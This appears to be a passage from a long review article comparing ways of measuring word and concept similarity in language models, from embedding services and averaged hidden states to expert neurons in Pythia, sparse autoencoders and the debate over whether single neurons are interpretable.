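The larger difficulty is that ada-002 does not generate text. OpenAI staff described how the company built its early embedding models in a paper from January 2022, *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues). They started from GPT models and trained them further on pairs of neighboring passages from the internet. The model reads each passage separately, and its last hidden state at a marker for the end of the text serves as the vector for the whole passage. Training then pulls the vectors of real neighbors together and pushes other pairs apart. For a batch of M pairs, the loss for passage $x_i$ and its true neighbor $y_i$ is

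$$-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(x_i,\,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s\cos(x_i,\,y_j)}}$$

where s is a learned scaling factor. The loss falls when the cosine with the true neighbor rises above the cosines with the other passages in the batch, of which there were about 5,000 for the largest model. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each $y_i$ to all the $x$'s, and the program averages the two.

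This training resembles negative sampling in word2vec, with passages in place of words, and the company optimizes the cosine directly. Developers train a text generator to predict the next token instead, and nothing in that training requires the cosines between its hidden states to track meaning. Neelakantan and colleagues explain that they needed separate embedding models because most left-to-right transformers do not learn a single vector for their input, and the information is spread over many hidden states.

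Another detail in the paper gives some support to the inference from ada-002 to GPT-3. The contrastive training did not work well from scratch, so the team had to start from a pretrained model. The finished vectors therefore depend partly on what a GPT model had learned. But we can't tell from the cosines which part comes from the GPT model and which from the extra training. The choice of training pairs also affects what counts as similar. OpenAI's models did very well at search and classification but worse than earlier models at rating sentence similarity, perhaps because neighboring passages are relevant to each other without meaning the same thing.

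Even the model that ada-002 was built from is uncertain. OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022) introduced ada-002 that December as a replacement for five models for search, similarity and code. According to OpenAI's documentation, the first generation of embedding models used the GPT-2/GPT-3 tokenizer and had a knowledge cutoff of August 2020, while ada-002 uses a newer tokenizer and has a cutoff of September 2021. It is therefore unlikely to be GPT-3 with a little extra training. In *What version of GPT is `text-embedding-ada-002` based on?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user listed these clues and noted that OpenAI had disclosed nothing else about the model's origin.

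This also affects the last analysis by Digutsch and Kosinski, who found that newer and more complex models favor meaning over co-occurrence more strongly. Their older models included XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were not trained to give similar texts similar vectors, while the newer ones were OpenAI embedding models. The trend could come from training for similarity rather than a change in how language models represent words.

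In their criticism, Fedzechkina and colleagues cite the priming study as an example of work on embeddings, but their own embedding baseline is the final hidden state of Pythia, which wasn't trained for similarity. Their correlation of 0.25 therefore doesn't show how well ada-002 would match the same human ratings.

### The same words in 13 models

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone et al., 2025) compares different kinds of word vectors, taken from 13 models, for about 80,000 words in the dictionary database WordNet. Word2vec had vectors for only about 50,000 of the words, and GloVe for about 60,000. For the open language models, the team, from Auburn University and the University of Central Florida, fed in each word alone and used the final hidden state, averaged over the word's pieces. One of the tests was word arithmetic, such as "Madrid minus Spain plus France".

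| Model | Kind of vector | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|
| ada-002 (OpenAI) | Embedding service | 41% |
| PaLM Gecko (Google) | Embedding service | 40% |
| GloVe | Static | 35% |
| word2vec | Static | 32% |
| SBERT | Small sentence-embedding model | 24% |
| LLaMA 2 | Final hidden state | 14% |
| OLMo | Final hidden state | 5% |
| LLaMA 3 | Final hidden state | 5% |
| Mistral | Final hidden state | 5% |
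| OpenELM | Final hidden state | 2% |

In Mahajan and colleagues' analogy tests, the two embedding services did better than the classical models, but the hidden states of all five open language models did worse than word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). The abstract's conclusion that large language models do better on analogies than classical ones therefore holds only for the services, which the paper counts as language models. The team also tried four other ways of solving the analogies. One of the two services came first each time, although ada-002 fell behind GloVe and word2vec with one of these methods.

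The researchers also computed the cosines for billions of word pairs and checked which models agreed. They were surprised that ada-002 and PaLM Gecko agreed with each other and with SBERT, a much smaller and older model. This is probably because SBERT, like the other two, was trained to put similar texts close together. If so, this training shapes the geometry of the vectors more than model size does, and a resemblance between two companies' embeddings may be weak evidence about either company's chat model.

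Ada-002, however, gave fairly high cosines even to random pairs of words, and it separated related from unrelated pairs less clearly than word2vec, GloVe, SBERT or PaLM Gecko. A raw cosine from ada-002 is therefore hard to interpret. Digutsch and Kosinski avoided this problem by standardizing all their cosines.

The poor results for open models don't show that these models lack the information either. A single word is an odd input for models designed for running text, and cosines in the last layers have distortions of their own. In a second experiment, Mahajan and colleagues put 1,200 words into sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how far each word's vector turned from one sentence to the next. In OLMo, it turned by 64 degrees on average when the word changed its sense and by 43 degrees when the sentence was only paraphrased. For SimCSE, an older sentence-embedding model,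 the figures were 55 and 25 degrees, so it distinguished changes of meaning from changes of wording more clearly. The team had to leave out the two commercial services because of restrictions on their programming interfaces.

### Averaging hidden states

If a single word is a poor input, the obvious remedy is to show the model the word in many sentences and average the results. This gives a fixed vector per word, like word2vec's, but one that comes from the hidden states of a known model. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested the idea on BERT, GPT-2 and several similar models. Suppose a word has k pieces and the researcher has n sentences that contain it. With $h_{ij}$ as the hidden state of piece j in sentence i at some chosen layer, the word's vector is

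$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{ij}\right)$$

The inner average combines the pieces, and the outer one combines the sentences. The researchers also tried taking the largest or smallest value at each position, but averaging worked best, and it worked far better than giving the model the word alone.

On SimLex-999, whose raters judged similarity rather than association, word2vec had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings and GloVe had 0.37. The larger version of BERT reached 0.50 with 100,000 sentences, or about 50 for each word in the tests, and 0.52 with a million. It also beat both static models on the three other sets of ratings. BERT had learned from about half as much text as GloVe. Bommasani and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why learning contextual vectors and then averaging them works better than learning static ones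 directly.

The best layer was usually an early one. With 100,000 sentences, the smaller BERT did best in the first quarter of its layers, and its performance fell sharply after that. With more sentences, the best layer came later. For the larger BERT on SimLex-999, it moved from layer 1 to 6 to 15, out of 24, as the number of sentences grew tenfold. Vectors in later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, so a stable average requires more of them. A researcher with fewer sentences would have missed the good information about word meaning that layer 15 evidently contained.

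The gains varied a lot between models. With 100,000 sentences, the larger version of XLNet, another model from the same period, scored 0.55 on SimLex-999, higher than BERT. GPT-2, the closest of these models to today's chat models, scored 0.45 on the same test, only slightly above word2vec. On a small set of 65 word pairs, GPT-2 scored 0.52, well below word2vec's 0.68.

Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, replaced the averaging with a new round of training. Their method, X2Static, works much like CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbors. CBOW represents the neighbors by averaging their static vectors. X2Static instead runs the sentence or paragraph through a language model and averages the hidden states from its last layer, which reflect word order and the relations between words. It then learns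 a static vector for each word that has a high dot product with the contexts where the word occurs and a low one with others. For a 12-layer model, training on 1.28 billion words of Wikipedia took less than a day on one graphics processor.

| Vectors | WordSim-353 (relatedness) | SimLex-999 (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, published vectors | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| fastText, published vectors | 0.60 | 0.42 |
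| Skip-gram, same Wikipedia text | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2, averaged | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, X2Static | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| BERT, X2Static | 0.76 | 0.54 |

These are correlations with human ratings. For the averaged vectors, Gupta and Jaggi used the layer that did best across five sets of ratings, which was layer 3 for BERT and layer 2 for GPT-2. The published GloVe vectors were trained on about 650 times as much text. The language models' advantage is clearest for similarity. For relatedness, a well-tuned skip-gram model trained on the same text beat the averaged vectors.

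These vectors improve on the older ones as maps of human meaning, but it is less clear that they describe the model they come from. Averaging discards everything that changes with context, which is most of what distinguishes BERT from word2vec. When Gupta and Jaggi used their static vectors to classify sentences, the best scored 68 on average, compared with 79 for BERT and 82 for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, although both models had the advantage of being trained further on each task. X2Static vectors are even further removed from the model than averages are, because they come from new training on Wikipedia and never occur inside BERT or GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues write that whether their averages are reliable proxies for the original model "still remains open".

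In their study of social bias, they hoped to use the averaged vectors to measure the biases of the models themselves. For the same vectors from BERT, one published measure of gender bias rose steadily until the second-to-last layer, while another stayed about the same across all layers. Estimates of BERT's bias could therefore vary widely depending on the layer and formula used.

### Concepts from definitions

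A more recent approach gives the model a description of a concept and records the model's hidden state before it names the concept. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a "reverse dictionary" task. The prompt contains some examples, each with a definition, an arrow and the word defined. It ends with a new definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and another arrow. A model that can do the task will continue with "moon". The researchers used the hidden state at that final arrow, from the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the concept.

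Taking the hidden state after the definition and the arrow is a clever choice, because hidden states near the top of a left-to-right model mostly represent the next token. When the input is just "moon", the next token could be almost anything, but after the definition and the arrow it should be "moon" itself. The definition also specifies which sense of a word such as "bat" the researcher means.

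The main model was LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters, and most of the definitions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The model produced the right word 80% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89% of the time with 24. The similarities between concepts from one-example prompts had a correlation of 0.80 with those from 120-example prompts, and this rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. With enough examples, the vectors therefore depend rather little on which ones the researcher chooses.

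The model's vectors also matched human judgments well. On SimLex-999, their correlation with human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText and 0.51 for static vectors that distinguish word senses. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's vectors predicted 52.4% of their choices and fastText's predicted 43.5%. Guessing would get a third of them right, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. The model did worst when people seemed to choose by color, perhaps because it had learned only from text. Its vectors were also better than fastText's at sorting objects into human categories.

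Xu and colleagues then turned to the brain. Three people had looked at pictures of 720 kinds of objects in a scanner, and the team tried to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the vectors for those objects. To find out what the language model adds to fastText, they shortened its vectors to the same length and computed

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{fastText}}$$

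The first term on the right is the share of variance that both sets of vectors explain, and the second is the share that only fastText explains. The language model added considerably more across the visual system, while fastText added little to the language model. The researchers report this as brain maps, not as one overall percentage. In the same comparison with vectors derived from 4.1 million human odd-one-out choices, the language model's own contribution was modest.

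This is the best evidence in favor of language-model vectors as a map of human meaning, but the comparison with fastText isn't quite fair. The language model received a definition of each concept and up to 72 worked examples, while fastText received only the word. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the definitions. One could test this by giving static vectors the same help, for instance by averaging the vectors of the words in each definition. The advantage also depends on the type of rating, since the language model and fastText both reached a correlation of about 0.75 on a set of 771 pairs rated for relatedness. The measure of similarity matters too. On SimLex-999, the language model's correlation was 0.71 with cosine and 0.77 with the rank correlation between the same vectors' coordinates.

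For studying the model itself, the method has a clear advantage over ada-002, because the vector comes from the model under study and leads directly to the word it produces. Xu and colleagues also compared 67 open models and found that those whose similarities were closest to LLaMA 3's tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models trained on more text tend both to have similarities closer to LLaMA 3's and to score higher, so this doesn't establish that the geometry causes the performance. The researchers also caution that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

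### The convenience of a single vector

Despite these doubts, people still use embedding services, mainly because they are available when hidden states are not. Xu and colleagues could only use open models because their method requires hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI do not normally provide for their chat models. For a psychologist who wants to study a commercial system, an embedding service may be the only source of vectors.

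It is also very easy to use. One call returns one vector, with no layer to choose, no pieces to average and no special hardware needed. OpenAI's documentation listed ada-002 at $0.0004 per 1,000 tokens, so the 80,000 words in the Auburn study would have cost less than a dollar. With fewer settings to choose, researchers also have fewer opportunities to pick the ones that give the most attractive result.

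Sentence encoders, including embedding services, can also represent whole statements. Durstewitz and Buehler used them to study how people differ from one another, which a single vector per word cannot show. They asked 125 participants for short definitions and turned each definition into a vector. The vectors grouped the definitions by concept even when the participants had not used the word itself. They also predicted, with 63% accuracy, which things a participant would include under a concept. Guessing would give 50%, and the consistency of people's own answers sets a limit of 89%. The results held across three encoders. The encoder need not resemble any chat model for this purpose, since the researchers use it only to measure the definitions.

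Cosine similarity is convenient, but it is limited as a way to understand a model. It combines the products of all the coordinates into a single number, so a few large shared coordinates can give the same result as hundreds of small ones. Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge that the individual dimensions of embedding spaces are not interpretable. Fedzechkina and colleagues object that a cosine might show that "animal" is closer to "dog" than to "daffodil", but not whether the model processes "animal" and "dog" with the same components.

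This objection is decisive against an embedding service, which returns only a final vector. It is weaker for open models, where a researcher can compute cosines at every layer, as Bommasani and colleagues did, and learn roughly how deep in the network a similarity appears. But a layer contains thousands of units, and a cosine over all of them cannot show which ones respond to dogs.

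## The case for looking at neurons

A researcher can find which units in a model respond to dogs by testing each unit separately. Suau and colleagues developed a way to search language models for single neurons that respond to a particular concept. They designed it for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, and showed that altering the activity of these "expert" neurons pushes the text toward the concept. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the same search to measure similarity. They reasoned that if a model treats cats and dogs as alike, many of the neurons that respond to one should also respond to the other.

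The team chose the method because it had already worked for everyday concepts such as "dog", and because it can separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "apple" the fruit and "Apple" the company. Every expert neuron also belongs to a known layer, so the team could look up where in the model a concept is and how early in training it appeared there.

### How a neuron qualifies as an expert

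The researchers had Mistral-7b-Instruct, an open chat model, write sentences containing each concept. Half came from a prompt asking for stories and half from one asking for facts. To find the experts for "cat", they took 400 of the cat sentences and 1,000 random sentences written for other concepts. They ran all 1,400 through the model under study and recorded how strongly each neuron responded.

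They then scored every neuron as if its only job were to detect cats. Imagine ranking the 1,400 sentences by the neuron's activation, with the strongest first. A perfect cat detector would put all 400 cat sentences at the top. Average precision measures how close a neuron comes to this:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

P is the number of cat sentences and $r_i$ is the rank of the i-th one. Each fraction is the share of cat sentences among the sentences down to that point. Suppose there were five sentences, two of them about cats. If the cat sentences came first and third, the score would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If they came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or about 0.33.

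In the real test, a neuron unrelated to cats would score about 0.29, because 400 of the 1,400 sentences are about cats. The team counted a neuron as an expert if it scored above a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The lowest threshold is fairly lenient, because a neuron would score about 0.5 if cat sentences and other sentences alternated down the ranking until the cat sentences ran out.

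The choice of comparison sentences also makes it easy for concepts to share experts. If there are 1,000 concepts, only about one of the 1,000 comparison sentences will be about dogs. A neuron that responds to all pets therefore scores almost as high for cats as one that responds only to cats, and it can qualify as an expert for both cats and dogs.

The final step compares the two sets of experts by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

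$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose "cat" has 300 experts and "dog" has 200, and 100 neurons belong to both sets. The two sets contain 400 different neurons in total, so their similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. Similarity ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Because these two sets differ in size, their similarity could be at most 0.67, which would happen if every expert for "dog" were also an expert for "cat".

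The method is of little use if each new batch of sentences produces different experts. Before the main study, the researchers tested this on GPT-2 with the words from 50 MEN pairs. They had GPT-4, Mistral and an internal Apple model each write 7,000 sentences per concept, varied the number of sentences, and repeated each search eight times with new random samples. The sets of experts from repeated searches had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8. For the concept "cat", using more than 300 sentences helped only slightly. GPT-4 wrote with a more varied vocabulary than Mistral, but this made too little difference to justify the cost.

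Using 2,000 comparison sentences instead of 1,000 made the results less stable at strict thresholds. The researchers suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include sentences related to the concept, since a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. Language models wrote all the text in these tests, so the tests don't show whether human-written sentences would pick out the same neurons.

### Agreement with human ratings

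In the main study, the team tested three sizes of Pythia on the 1,000 word pairs in MEN's test set. At a threshold of 0.5, expert overlap correlated with human ratings at 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters (learned numbers), 0.77 for the one with 1 billion, and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion. The team reports agreement between humans of 0.84, which is presumably based on averaged ratings, since two of MEN's creators agreed at only 0.68.

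The final-layer vectors scored 0.25 at best, and their scores also varied more from one stage of training to the next. However, the neurons had the advantage of 400 sentences per concept, while the model saw each word alone for the final-layer vectors. Fedzechkina and colleagues had predicted that neurons would do better because the method can separate word senses. Their main comparison doesn't test this explanation. Testing it would require comparing words with one sense to words with several.

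The most lenient threshold gave the best results. The researchers also tried dropping the threshold and taking the cosine between two concepts' full lists of average precision scores, one score per neuron. The correlations with people were nearly the same. They concluded that the size of a neuron's score matters less than whether it is above 0.5, which they treat as the line between a positive and a negative association with the concept. But chance in this test is 0.29, so a neuron that scores 0.4 has a positive association and still doesn't count as an expert. The two results may instead mean that much of the information about similarity is in moderately selective neurons, and that a few highly selective ones for each concept would not be enough to recover it.

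Word2vec had done just as well on MEN, so the score of 0.79 is mainly interesting as a result about Pythia. It shows that the responses of the model's units contain information about how people relate words.

Model size made little difference, at least above a billion parameters. The researchers caution that the task may be too easy to reveal differences between the models. The models are also similar in ability, with average scores of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.32 on eight standard benchmarks.

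### Where the experts are and when they appear

Pythia's developers published checkpoints of each model from many points in training, and trained all sizes on the same data in the same order. Fedzechkina and colleagues looked at seven of these checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000. Expert overlap already had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings at step 512. By about step 4,000, the division of experts between attention layers and MLPs had settled, and so had the hierarchical structure described below.

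The individual neurons took longer to settle, and the most selective experts took the longest. Before step 36,000, a concept's experts at one checkpoint overlapped little with its experts at the next. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had not yet acquired semantic knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it already agreed with people. It seems more likely that the pattern of similarities between concepts forms first and that the model then keeps changing which neurons produce it.

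In the finished models, MLPs contained more experts than attention layers did, and deeper MLPs contained more than earlier ones. In the attention layers, experts were most common in the deep layers and, unexpectedly, in the first. But at the strictest threshold, 0.9, more of the experts were in earlier layers, possibly because early layers still mostly represent the current word, so a neuron there can detect "cat" almost perfectly by responding to the word itself. Larger models had more experts per concept, even as a share of all their neurons, and more experts that were highly selective.

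### Testing for a hierarchy

People organize many concepts in levels, with "dog" and "cat" under "animal". To look for this in Pythia, the researchers made ten groups of words, each with a category and four members. They first found the neurons that are experts for all four members, then calculated what percentage of these are also experts for the category. With E(c) as the set of experts for a concept c, the formula is

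$$\frac{\left|E(\text{super}) \cap \bigcap_{i=1}^{4} E(\text{sub}_i)\right|}{\left|\bigcap_{i=1}^{4} E(\text{sub}_i)\right|} \times 100$$

where "super" is the category and the "subs" are its members. For animals, the members were "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", and 42.46% of the experts common to all four were also experts for "animal".

To interpret this number, we need to know how much overlap to expect between unrelated words, so the researchers calculated two baselines. The first pairs a category with random words, such as "animal" with "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red". The second pairs it with members of a different category, such as "animal" with four items of clothing. The table gives some results for the largest model.

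| Category | Own members | Random words | Members of another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 32.31% | 2.56% | 5.68% |
| Animal | 42.46% | 0.58% | 8.31% |
| Colour | 54.35% | 4.83% | 2.66% |
| Vehicle | 73.61% | 6.12% | 14.61% |
| Sport | 75.76% | 9.24% | 12.67% |

The true percentages were far above both baselines in all ten categories, and the smaller models gave similar results. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes dogs as a kind of animal. The test doesn't quite establish this, because both baselines use unrelated words. A related word that doesn't name their category, such as "zoo", might share just as many neurons with the four animals as "animal" does. The results do show that some of the model's neurons respond to a whole group of related words, including the name of their category.

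Another finding from the study fits this more cautious interpretation. In pairwise comparisons, members of a category usually shared more experts with each other than with the category word. "Motorcycle" and "bicycle", for example, overlapped more than either did with "vehicle". The researchers suggest that members of a category may simply occur in more similar contexts, and that would also lead word2vec to place them close together.

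A more direct test would be to activate the neurons shared by "animal" and "dog" and read what the model then writes. The team decided against this, even though their method comes from steering. They would have had to choose how many neurons to activate, and both earlier steering work and their own preliminary trials had shown that this choice affects the quality of the text and how strongly the concept comes through. They also had no clear prediction about the effect. The study therefore shows which neurons respond to a concept, but not what the shared ones contribute to the model's output.

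The researchers also note that they studied only simple similarity between concepts, and only in the Pythia models. They couldn't find out why vehicles form a tighter group than occupations, because Pythia's training text is no longer available and they couldn't count how often each category occurs in it.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

By the time the study appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in late 2025, Fedzechkina and colleagues had renamed it *ExpertLens* and added a comparison with sentence embeddings. *ExpertLens*, as published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), reports that expert neurons agree with people significantly better than word embeddings, sentence embeddings and the features of sparse autoencoders do. It also describes this agreement as matching the level between humans, while the first version described it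 as approaching that level.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders is the most interesting of these, because they are the usual alternative to studying neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. In a simple version, it takes a vector of activations x and computes

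$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where f is the list of features and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts the W's and b's to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the balance. The list f is usually much longer than x. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept, such as cats, even if the original units each respond to several.

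*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, points out that an autoencoder finds its features without labels, while most steering methods start from a behavior the researcher has picked in advance. The search for expert neurons also starts from a chosen concept. Its advantage is that it needs no second network, and the units it finds are part of the original model.

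*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on five sets of labeled text and found that autoencoders performed better than the models' own units. One test compared the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, all four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units. For an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, the share was 18%.

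They also measured how well a single unit's activations separate the concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of encyclopedia texts with 14 topics, Gemma's own units scored 0.41, compared with 0.62 for the autoencoder with 16,000 features and 0.68 for one with 65,000. Features that are seldom active can get high scores more easily, since the researchers gave a 1 to any unit whose activations all came from one concept. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the hidden state, so the results are little evidence about the units inside the MLPs.

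Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to remove one concept from the model without damaging others. One method they used was AURA, from Suau and colleagues. Like the search for expert neurons, it scores each unit as a detector of the concept, then turns down those that do better than chance. AURA was more precise with autoencoder features than with the model's own units in all 40 comparisons. When the researchers switched units off completely, the features did better in only 19 of 40.

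These results and those in *ExpertLens* can both be right, because they are based on different measures. A neuron that responds to both cats and dogs lowers a model's score for separating concepts but helps the model match human ratings, since people consider cats and dogs closely related. If each feature stood for exactly one animal, the features would be ideal for removing cats from a model, but any two animals would have no features in common, so their Jaccard similarity would be zero.

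### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The main reason to use autoencoders is a widespread view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts too much to be interpretable. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons will store unrelated concepts in the same neurons, because concepts that rarely occur together interfere little with each other. If so, which concepts share a neuron is largely arbitrary, and overlap between expert neurons should be a poor guide to meaning.

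Measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm the problem in language models. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Researchers at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped find the original examples of superposition. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the cat-and-car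 neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of what looks like random mixing comes from neurons spreading from one concept to its neighbors during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

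Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or several. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

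*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, offers more systematic measurements. It studied a newer Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, a design called a mixture of experts (unrelated to expert neurons). Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest.

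The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using this description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy task. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

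The sparsity result looks less impressive in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons, or about 286,000 per token, while the smallest had to keep 37.9%, or about 14,000. Bigger models thus use a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them, so a full account of how a large model handles one word could be very long even if every neuron were easy to describe. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share also rises from about 8% to 18% when the test includes a block that every token passes through, which the original test left out. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

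All of this work uses open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques would work on their unpublished architectures.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* interprets these vectors by the words they make more likely. It describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron responds to unrelated concepts, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely, because the tool is called John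 the Ripper and the Gospel is John's.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less, though a neuron like the one for "John" can take part in unrelated facts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

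Other recent work also finds neurons more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder features do. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods. The selected neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples.

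### Mixed neurons and expert overlap

The Apple study's measure depends on neurons that group related concepts, such as cats and dogs, more often than unrelated ones. Cammarata describes such neurons when he writes about concepts spreading to their neighbors. The measure doesn't require each neuron to have one meaning, and it would fail if each responded to a single word, because no two words would ever share an expert.

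The correlation of 0.79 is some evidence that Pythia has many such neurons. If most of its experts combined concepts at random, the overlap between two concepts' experts would have little to do with people's judgments of how related the words are. But the measure pools all of a concept's experts, so the correlation could be high even if a good number of them were arbitrary mixtures, as long as those mixtures didn't favor particular pairs of words. A high correlation for the whole set therefore doesn't show that any particular neuron in it is about cats.

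The "John" neuron shows another way the overlap could mislead. Fedzechkina and colleagues select neurons by the sentences that activate them, without looking at what the neurons add to the hidden state. A neuron like the "John" neuron could qualify as an expert for both "password" and "gospel" and make the two concepts look slightly more similar, even though they share only a name that the model is about to produce.

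The newer findings also may not fully apply to Pythia, which is older than the Qwen and Llama models in these studies. Cammarata attributes part of the improvement since InceptionV1 to changes in architecture, so neurons in older language models may be more mixed. Some of Pythia's experts are in its attention layers, while the recent measurements cover only neurons in MLPs.

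## Is the gap in the representation or in the readout?

When Fedzechkina and colleagues compared expert neurons with embeddings from the same Pythia models, the neurons reached a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings and the embeddings reached 0.25 at best. The two methods use different parts of the model, but they also differ in other ways.

| | Expert neurons | Embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|
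| Text given to the model | 400 sentences about the word, 1,000 about other words | The word alone |
| Layers | All | The last |
| Labels | The method knows which sentences are about the word | None |
| Units | Single outputs of attention layers and MLPs | All coordinates of the hidden state |
| Measure of similarity | Overlap between two sets of experts | Cosine between two raw vectors |

Any of these could account for part of the gap. The neurons probably don't contain information that the hidden states lack altogether, because a model computes its MLP neurons from the hidden state at the same position. Any information about cats in a neuron's output must already be in that hidden state. The last layer may have lost some of this information, or may hold it in a form that cosine doesn't pick up. It would therefore be useful to measure how much better the hidden states would do with a better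 readout.

### Context and layer

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on context and layer. It tests how well the hidden states of ten models predict 58 features of words. Most come from people, including ratings of how concrete or pleasant a word is and how strongly its meaning involves smell or touch, as well as how quickly people recognize it. Sixteen come from text and measure how frequent a word is or how varied its contexts are. Five of the models process text in both directions, as BERT does. The other five, which include Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, process it from left to right and have 14 to 32 billion parameters.

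The researchers obtained each word's vector in three ways. With $h_\ell(w,c)$ as the hidden state of word w at layer ℓ in context c, the formulas are

$$\text{isolated} = h_\ell(w,\varnothing), \qquad \text{template} = h_\ell(w,t), \qquad \text{averaged} = \frac{h_\ell(w,s_1) + \dots + h_\ell(w,s_{50})}{50}$$

The isolated method gives the model only the word. The template method puts the word into a fixed question, t, "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The averaged method takes the mean over 50 sentences of web text, $s_1$ to $s_{50}$, that contain the word.

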